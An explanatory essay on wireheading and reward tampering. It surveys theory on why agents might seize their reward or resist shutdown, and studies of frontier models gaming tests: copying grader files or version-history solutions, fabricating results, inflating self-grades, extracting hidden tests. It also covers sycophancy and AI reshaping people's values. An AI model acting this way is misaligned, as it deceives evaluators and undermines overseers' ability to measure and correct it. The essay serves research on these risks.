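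Some tampering can still pass the test. A sensor stuck at 0 goes unnoticed in a position where the agent expected a 0 anyway. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor this way, but it could do so by accident, and somebody else could do it deliberately. A more serious difficulty is that one of the candidate utility functions might value the observed reward itself. That candidate fits the evidence whether or not anyone has tampered with the signal. Everitt and Hutter hope that agents would start out thinking that candidate very unlikely.

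### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses causal diagrams to identify when a design gives an agent an incentive to tamper. An arrow in a diagram means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with something for reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. If designers break every such chain, the incentive disappears, however capable the agent becomes. If a chain remains, it shows only that an incentive is possible.

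In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's actions can affect its future reward function and, through it, its future reward. An idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs stops changes to the reward function from affecting how the agent scores its plans. The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. Let θₜ be the settings of the reward function at step t. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future states sₜ, while at step k the modified agent tries to maximise the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ). It can predict that changing its reward function to favour rocks would lead it to fill the store with rocks, but its current reward function gives rocks no reward.

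The agent's later selves will still act on whatever reward function they have by then. An agent that takes this into account will resist changes to its reward function, even corrections, so this remedy for wireheading can also lock in the agent's values. An agent can instead be designed to plan as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions, even though that may be false. Such an agent has no reason to seek or resist changes to its reward function.

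The grid world of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function favours rocks until the agent passes the user, shows the difference.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then gathers both |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks |
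| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up gathering diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the designers want | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Predicts what the user would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that the user would have taught it to value diamonds, and gathers them |

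The last three designs all succeed here, but each depends on assumptions that could fail elsewhere. An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function won't protect the function from accidents. It is also safe only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

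An agent that treats corrections as evidence needs an accurate model of how people's feedback relates to what they want. If the model is poor, the agent might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It also has an incentive to learn more about what people want, and might interrogate them by force. An agent that relies on a hypothetical safe policy could ignore a badly needed correction if the user would never have made it had the agent followed that policy.

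An agent can also exploit false inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adapts Hibbard's proposal to this problem by applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Because the car would believe that it hadn't arrived, the GPS bug would earn it no reward.

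However, the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. An agent that is 90% confident it has arrived might record that belief as (0.9, 0.1), then record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. Unless someone updated the reward function, it would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent also needs observations that sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, since its beliefs can't contain information it never received.

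None of these designs ensures that the reward function describes what people want. The AI in Armstrong's example that fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide could judge every plan by its current reward function, keep all its barometers accurate and still cause a disaster.

### Do trained systems want reward?

The analyses so far assume an agent that maximises a known quantity. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a neural network a goal so directly, so whether the trained network seeks reward is a separate question.

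In his essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that an AI usually won't seize its own reward signal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, presents the essay alongside an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, with a request for evidence either way.

On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If it later learns about the button, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect rubbish. A robot that cares about rubbish would therefore leave the button alone, much as a person might refuse heroin because of what it would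 do to their family life.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner argues that this need not eventually produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat that as their main aim in life.

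Turner's argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan by predicting future rewards. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward. Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Systems that search possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward look much more like Ring and Orseau's agent than like a robot with a strong habit of clearing up rubbish.

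Large language models create another difficulty for Turner because they learn from huge amounts of text, including text about AI and reward, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still expects that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a system whose main aim is reward. Experiments have begun to test how often language models tamper with their reward.

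Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a more worrying conclusion about advanced agents that have to work out what their goal is. Suppose people send an agent a large reward when something about the world pleases them. The agent could conclude that people liked what had happened in the world, or that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute the second hypothesis. An agent that acts on the second hypothesis has a reason to take over the process that sends the reward. Everitt and Hutter's utility function that always fits the evidence poses the same difficulty, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne centre their argument on it.

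Cohen and colleagues say that their argument needs a few assumptions, and they discuss several ways to avoid the problem:

- making agents myopic, so that they give little weight to later rewards;
- training them to imitate people;
- quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the better plans that a trusted source might propose, instead of always taking the best plan it can find;
- making agents averse to risk;
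- inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers people's goals from what they do.

They have concerns about all of these approaches. The worked example shows one drawback of myopia. The agent with a discount factor of 0.7 turns down the box, but it would also turn down a legitimate project that took two steps without reward to set up and then gave a reward of 1 per step. Inverse reinforcement learning can fail in the same way as learning from reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent may tamper with its evidence about people's behaviour so that their goals appear easier to satisfy.

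Cohen's group and Turner could both be right, because they largely discuss different agents. Turner's robot already cares about rubbish when it discovers the button. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that is still working out what it should care about, using reward as its main evidence. A real system might resemble either, depending on how far it plans ahead and whether it understood reward before its other goals formed.

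Turner is right that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of AI and suffering, also thinks that sophisticated agents may abstain from wireheading. But sophistication keeps an agent from wireheading only if the agent cares about something other than reward. A sophisticated agent that wants reward will be better at getting it, and people may struggle to tell the two kinds of agent apart while the reward is out of reach.

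### When would a wireheading AI be dangerous?

A wireheading AI might stop working, much as Eurisko did on its idle nights. It would then be useless, but its owners could switch it off and try again. It could still do harm if people depended on it, for example to control a power grid or drive a car on a motorway.

The danger is much greater if the AI acts to protect its supply of reward. Once the agent in the worked example has set up its box, its future rewards are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if nothing can interrupt them. If there is a 5% chance at every step that someone will disconnect the box for good, they are worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The agent would therefore gain from spending two steps without reward on a defence that removed the risk. That plan is worth about 7.3, even allowing for the chance that the owners disconnect the box in the meantime.

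Patience greatly increases an AI's incentive to seize its reward signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a secure stream of rewards is worth 100 and an insecure one only about 17. Designers can't remove patience without making the AI less useful for long projects.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider an agent whose program the environment can overwrite. For simplicity, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives zero reward. The intact agent can use the delusion box to give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only by becoming the simpleton. Its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own program. The argument assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works, but Ring and Orseau expect agents that have to learn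 this to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the delusion box by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Hiding and negotiating need not hurt anyone, but the threats would include people who might switch the agent off. Even a very secure agent could usually lower the risk a little further by acquiring more resources, and capping its reward per step wouldn't remove that incentive. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and his colleagues extend this reasoning to conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

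A wireheading AI is more likely to be harmless if it gives little weight to the future, doesn't understand that people could stop it, or can't do much to prevent them. More capable AI systems may well understand that people could stop them. An agent that can model its own sensors well enough to take them over can probably also work out what its owners will do when it stops doing its job.

Whether a self-deceiving agent can still notice threats depends on how much of its input it has to falsify. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it observes, so it can't see anyone coming to switch it off. Their reinforcement-learning agent has to falsify only its reward, a single number, so it can keep watching the world.

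## Do current AI systems tamper with their own rewards?

Current AI systems often cheat on the tests people set them, mostly by finding the answer instead of working it out. They alter the scoring much less often. When they do, it is hard to tell whether they are pursuing a high score or repeating something that training reinforced.

### A model that marks its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a very direct test. The experimenters trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

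- In the control condition, the reward was an outside score for the model's answer.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignored this grade and still came from the outside score.
- In the "self-grade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward. Training ran for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning.

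When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries, its reward rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy, measured by how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The experimenters also measured grade inflation, the gap between a model's average self-grade and its average accuracy. In summarisation the gap was about 0.55 when the grade didn't set the reward and about 0.92 when it did, an increase of about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, since a good summary can use different words from the reference. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral-7B was an exception in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its answers right.

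Inflating a grade takes no setup time, unlike building the delusion box, so a model can gain from it however little weight it gives to later rewards.

The experiment shows that ordinary training will reinforce a false measurement if it raises the reward, but that result was close to guaranteed. In the self-grade condition, a better summary could raise the reward only if the model gave it a higher grade, so training didn't require the model to learn the task. The model's low accuracy doesn't show that it compared summarising with tampering and preferred tampering.

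The experiment also doesn't show that either model was pursuing reward. As Turner's argument would suggest, a model that had only learned to write a high number after every summary would produce the same results as one that understood the number was its reward and tried to raise it. The experimenters say that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or do it more subtly. They warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate grades that don't set its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

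### How often do frontier models cheat?

Developers usually reward coding models for passing hidden tests. A model can't earn that reward just by saying it passed, but it can still look for a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could do every job honestly, but shortcuts were available. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

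In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It noticed a file that belonged to the grading system and copied the answers from it. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report how well it performed. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the checker never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible results and handed in an empty file.

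Reinforcement learning seems to encourage this behaviour. DeepSeek-V3 shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, and it cheated in only 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the jobs, with o3 rising from 11.8% to 19.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, although the smallest increases could be due to chance.

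The models Thaman studied all date from 2025 or earlier. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked at newer ones, auditing 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task. AI judges read the record of each run and counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got round the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this was relevant to its grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31.

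Rates were highest on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software to meet a written request and hidden tests check the result.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

On the other four benchmarks in the audit, no model's rate exceeded 13%. SWE-bench Pro had an unusual weakness because its software came with a version history, a record of every change to the code, which sometimes included the later change that solved the task. Agents found that change and copied it.

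The sharp fall in cheating in the two newest models is hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment because they did not standardise access to the version history or the internet, and a change in access might also have caused it. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains little of the fall, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

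Coding models may search for a task's answer even when it has been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui cut off internet access and removed later changes from the version history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one at some point. The models typically began with an honest attempt and turned to the version history when they got stuck. If that failed, they searched parts of the storage that programmers rarely touch, and then the rest of the disk.

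Developers have also reported reward hacking in the documents they release with recent frontier models, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). In the paper's experiments, a model penalised for every hack that a monitor detected stopped using those hacks but still learned the ones the monitor missed. A low measured rate of hacking could therefore mean that a model hacks less, or that it hacks in ways nobody has thought to check.

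Better-designed tests reduce exploits. Thaman moved the grading files out of reach, checked intermediate steps and tightened the format rules. The overall exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed.

### How cheating distorts a measurement of ability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran into this problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

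The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs, as METR (2026) reported in June:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out discards all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

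METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The 0% rate for GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro could mean either that the model cheats less or that it has learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. In August 2026 METR also reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

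### Exploiting a flawed test or altering the measurement

Most of these cases are reward hacking in the broad sense, and few are reward tampering. The difference affects what designers should do. They can repair a flawed test, but a better test won't help if the system can rewrite the result. In that case, they need to remove the system's access to its own measurements.

| Case | What the system did | Class |
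|---|---|---|
| Self-grading experiment | Gave itself top grades, which set its reward | Altered the measurement |
| o3 searching a log | Copied answers from a grading file | Exploited a flawed test |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero training a model | Made up results that nobody checked | Exploited a flawed test |
| Thaman's "tampering" category | Changed checking programs, scoring scripts or settings | Altered the measurement |
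| Agents on SWE-bench Pro | Copied the solution from the version history | Exploited a flawed test |
| Luo and colleagues' "test manipulation" category | Weakened tests or added empty ones | Altered the measurement |
| Coding models in Gui's study | Searched for answers that weren't there | Tried to exploit a flawed test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Extracted hidden tests and answers | Exploited a flawed test |

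The self-grading models don't fit neatly into the second class. They controlled the measurement completely, but only because the experimenters had given them control, so they didn't have to discover the channel or take it from anyone.

Luo and colleagues' audit also includes a borderline case. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program to beat others in a simulated contest. It read the simulator's code and found that the contest's random numbers depended on the contents of the competing programs. It then tried adding various meaningless numbers to its own program and kept the one that produced the most wins. This changed the measured result without improving the program. But the agent changed only its own entry, which it was allowed to do, so this is better described as exploiting a flaw in the simulator than as tampering.

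Tampering made up about 19% of the exploits that Thaman recorded, or roughly 1% of all runs. These figures may be too high, because Thaman's rules treated any write to the task folder as attempted tampering and gave tampering priority when a run involved several kinds of exploit. But the rules could also have missed subtler tampering. In one plainly deliberate case, a model reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speed-up without making the program much faster, and that this was easier than rewriting the algorithm.

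Tampering seems even rarer in the newer audit. Luo and colleagues found violations by GPT-5.6 Sol on 86 of the tasks they compared across the benchmarks, and recorded 84 instances of it using reference solutions or hidden test data. The two counts aren't directly comparable because one run can fall into several categories, but copying evidently accounts for nearly all of its cheating. Gui's study could not have found any tampering with tests, because the models had read-only access.

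Another reason to keep the count low is that a benchmark score is usually not a reward. The models in these audits had already finished training, so a higher score reinforced nothing. An agent that edits a test during an evaluation therefore isn't changing its own reward, though the same edit during training would be reward tampering. Of the cases in the table, only the self-grading experiment involved a model altering a signal that was training it at the time.

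Researchers have long suspected that models that game their instructions could go on to the more serious behavior of tampering with their rewards. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, studied this in a controlled setting. The models it used are now several generations old, so the paper is useful mainly as history.

A later Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), suggests that exploiting flawed tests can have serious effects even without tampering. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to hack its rewards in coding environments could become more broadly misaligned. In some evaluations it pretended to share its developers' aims or engaged in something like sabotage, and certain changes to training reduced these effects. If that result holds for current models, copied answers may be harmful even though the scoring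 system was intact.

### Habit or reward-seeking?

A post on OpenAI's alignment blog defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader in some way and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model acting from habit does what worked in training, whether or not it has such beliefs.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models are seeking reward or following learned habits. Gui thinks the models' searches are a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked the answer. Different models used similar sequences of commands and kept searching where there was nothing to find, which fits this explanation. But a reward-seeker that didn't know the history had been stripped would also search it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks more like a reward-seeker in the run where it read the checking program and tailored a fake submission to it, though reading the checker first could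 also be a habit.

Differences between tests are similarly ambiguous. Luo and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps partly because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. A model that seeks reward would use a visible scoring function, but one that cheats out of habit would also have more to exploit if it could see how it was scored.

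Models' stated reasoning can't settle the matter either, because it may be incomplete or inaccurate. In Thaman's runs, among exploits where the model's reasoning was visible, 72% came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. The other 28% had no explicit rationale.

A better experiment would change only what the model believes about its grader. Researchers could take a model that already copies answers and give it the same tasks with the same answers within reach. They could tell the model in one group of runs that only automatic tests will count, in a second that a reviewer will reject copied work, and in a third that nobody will score the result. A model that copies purely from habit should do so at about the same rate in all three groups. A reward-seeker should copy much less in the second group and would have no grade to gain by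 copying in the third.

This wouldn't be conclusive, because the model also learns from the mention of a reviewer that copying is against the rules. A well-meaning model that had misunderstood the task would stop copying too. The researchers would also need a grader that rewards something the user doesn't want and training never reinforced. For example, a user could ask for a short program, while a file in the same folder shows that the grader gives extra points for long ones. A habit of cheating wouldn't lead the model to pad its program, but a reward-seeker would have a reason to. In a comparison group, the same file would describe the grader for an unrelated project. If the model padded its program there too, it would just be responding to the suggestion that longer programs are better.

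The researchers could test specifically for tampering by letting the model edit the file that stores its score. The file should use a format the model never saw in training, and editing it should take time away from the task, so that the model has to choose between the two. If the model edited the score only when it believed the file determined its grade, that would be much stronger evidence of reward-seeking than any of the cases so far.

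Even then, the model might not want reward for its own sake. OpenAI points out that a model could seek its grader's approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the results wouldn't affect its training or deployment, then seeing whether it still tried to maximise its score. But the test would work only if the model believed them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation, so a similar model might recognise the experiment and behave differently.

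## Could most of a society end up wireheading?

Most of a society could end up wireheading if people chose to, if competing products gradually moved towards it, or if a powerful AI made people easier to satisfy instead of improving their lives. Choice alone probably wouldn't lead most people to wirehead, because many would be cautious or uninterested. Current chatbots show a weak form of the second route. The third, in which an AI changes people, is the most worrying because their reluctance might not stop it, but there is also the least direct evidence for it.

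### If people choose it

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexey Turchin and a co-author argue that wireheading could contribute to the decline of civilisation. Technology keeps making it cheaper and easier to stimulate the brain's reward system. People who do so intensely may lose interest in work, children and their own health. Births would then fall and deaths rise, which could help cause a collapse and perhaps, much later, extinction. Turchin and his co-author expect unemployment and a basic income to increase demand for wireheading, since people with free time and little money would look for cheap pleasures. They think wireheading is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, because everybody would have to do it at the same time.

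Brain implants are far too expensive and risky to have this effect today. Turchin and his co-author put the price of deep brain stimulation at $30,000–50,000, with a 3% risk of bleeding in the brain and a 3–5% risk of an infection that requires more surgery. They argue that a method would have to meet several conditions to threaten the whole world:

- it spreads as knowledge, or needs only materials that are easy to get;
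- it is simple to use;
- it tempts users to keep increasing the dose;
- it gives users a reason to pass it on;
- it seems harmless at first, and the damage appears later;
- it overwhelms the police and public health campaigns;
- it comes with an ideology that justifies it.

A cheap adjustment to an implant that millions of people already had might spread wireheading through most of a society. Home-grown drugs might too, since researchers had engineered yeast to make an opioid by 2015. But the harm would have to develop at an unlucky speed. If users died quickly, others would stay away, and if the harm built up very slowly, society would have time to adapt.

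Much of the argument rests on the claim that wireheading is "not self-limiting", meaning that nothing about the pleasure makes users stop before it harms them. This is true of some individuals, including Portenoy's patient. But Turchin and his co-author cite an experiment in which monkeys had unlimited access to stimulants. Many died within days, yet one survivor didn't keep increasing its dose and was eating normally again by the thirteenth day. *Wireheading Done Right*, an online essay that defends a carefully designed form of wireheading, claims that people with electrodes feel compelled to use them when they're suffering but can usually hold off when they already feel good.

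The claim is weaker still for whole populations. Turchin and his co-author admit that most people never try hard drugs, even though they know about them and could get them. They also think a variety of artificial pleasures offers some protection, because most people would rather have a varied life than press one button. But heroin is illegal, damages users' health and has a terrible reputation. A safe, legal implant might attract far more people, so the history of drugs can't show that wireheading would stay rare.

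A society's decline could also limit wireheading by closing the factories and hospitals that implants depend on. Turchin and his co-author reply that some methods, such as genetically modified plants that produce drugs, could survive a collapse. That reply covers drugs but not implants that need surgeons and spare parts.

### If products drift towards it

Companies could move people towards wireheading without anyone intending it. Suppose several companies train their chatbots on the answers that users rate most highly. Users give high ratings to answers that make them feel good, even when those answers don't help them. A company that refuses to exploit this tendency may lose customers to one that does, so all the products may come to provide good feelings more directly.

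Flattery is one example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the poster that they weren't at fault.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In the live conversations, people whose chatbot flattered them rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot disagreed with them. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In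 the imagined conflicts, the differences were about 2 points and 1.5 points. Yet in both experiments people rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again.

These effects may overstate the influence of flattery because, in the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. A comparison with a neutral chatbot might have produced smaller differences. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after one session, not whether they came back.

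In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the engaging voice was associated with slightly less emotional dependence than text (a regression coefficient of −0.11).

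People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial (coefficient for daily use 0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10). But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one left people better or worse off.

A third experiment tested whether people can come to want an AI's company more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm and acting eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the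 warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points.

Attachment followed a different pattern. People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the cold ones, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened over the month. At the end they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

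Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. This group included many people who used the cold versions, so 23% is not the share of people whom the warm versions made dependent. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 users, or 4 percentage points. Discussing emotional and personal matters with a warm version produced one extra case for every 11 users, compared with discussing politics with a cold version.

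People can use a product heavily without enjoying it much, as with brain stimulation. A company that measures success by how often people return could therefore mistake growing attachment for a better product.

All of this is still far from direct stimulation of reward. A chatbot can affect people's feelings only through what they read or hear, and they can get bored with it, but Olds's rats pressed their levers at the same rate for months. In Kirk's experiment, the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 were becoming warmer, though the typical 2025 model was still below the most appealing level. If companies follow users' preferences, they might stop near that level, while a device that acted directly on the brain might have no such stopping point.

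### If an AI changes people instead of their circumstances

An AI that learns what people value and aims to satisfy them can change the world to fit their values or, if it can influence those values, make them easier to satisfy. Similarly, a cook who has to satisfy every order could learn to make more dishes or persuade the customers to want only toast. Wireheaded people might be the easiest to satisfy. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because the AI's goal of giving people what they value stays the same while the people change.

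Telling the AI not to influence people's values wouldn't solve the problem. People's values depend partly on their upbringing, culture and experiences, and a powerful AI would affect all of these just by doing its job. If the designers made the AI follow the values people held before it existed, it would be relying on people who had no considered views about technologies that arrived later. Asking people afterwards whether they approved of the change in their values might not reveal a problem, because wireheaded people would probably approve.

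Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They call a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time a "cognitive state", θ. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores what happens. Because the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, its designers have to decide which θ's reward function to use.

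In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps the AI earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving Bob alone. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

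Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person can have two reward functions and can't go back after changing from one to the other. If the change permits a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead and maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction will make the change, however large the initial loss. Suppose an AI can keep a woman's satisfaction at 8 out of 10 each day by improving her life. If it wireheads her instead, she loses 100 points once, but her satisfaction is then 10 every day, which makes up the loss in 50 days. The AI would have no such incentive if it could make her ordinary life just as satisfying.

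Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give an AI. Applied to wireheading, they would probably have these effects:

| Whose values the AI uses | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Wireheads people if it plans far enough ahead |
| The person's at the end | Wireheads people, because their earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | Usually respects an initial objection, but may hold people to values they would have outgrown |
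| Those the person would have had without the AI | Usually refuses, unless people would have come to want wireheading anyway |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how those values develop | Can't make people want wireheading, but may be able to do little else |
| The person's at each moment, ignoring all later effects | Refuses if people dislike the change at first, but may wirehead them if it pleases them immediately |
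| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on whether they chose well |
| Every set the person could come to hold | Refuses if any of them makes wireheading worse than inaction, but may do nothing at all |

Using the person's initial values avoids wireheading but risks hardening those values. It also doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

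The last objective in the table requires every version of the person to expect at least as much reward from the AI's plan as from the AI doing nothing. In symbols, EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach. This would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories. But it could stop an AI from helping someone leave a cult, because the version of that person who still believed might object.

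Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits harmful influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Their analysis describes what an ideal planner would do, and trained systems may not plan that way. But they note that training a language model on people's ratings resembles the second objective in the table, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. The flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured may be a small example of the same incentive.

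### Would abstainers inherit the future?

One reply to the decline argument is that people who refuse to wirehead will have more children and eventually replace those who accept. Turchin and his co-author expect natural selection to have this effect in the long run, but doubt whether humanity would have enough time. A simple model shows how long it might take. Suppose 1% of people abstain and their numbers grow by 1% a year, while everyone else wireheads and their numbers shrink by 2% a year. The groups are equal when (1.01/0.98)ᵗ = 99, which takes about 152 years. By then the total population has fallen to about 9% of its original size, so in this model the abstainers become the majority only after most of the decline has happened.

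The result changes if some abstainers, or their children, take up wireheading each year:

| Abstainers who convert each year | Change in abstainers' numbers | Groups equal after | Total population then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1% a year | 152 years | 9% of the original |
| 0.5% | +0.5% a year | 192 years | 5% |
| 1% | Almost constant | 264 years | 2% |
| 2% | −1% a year | Never | – |

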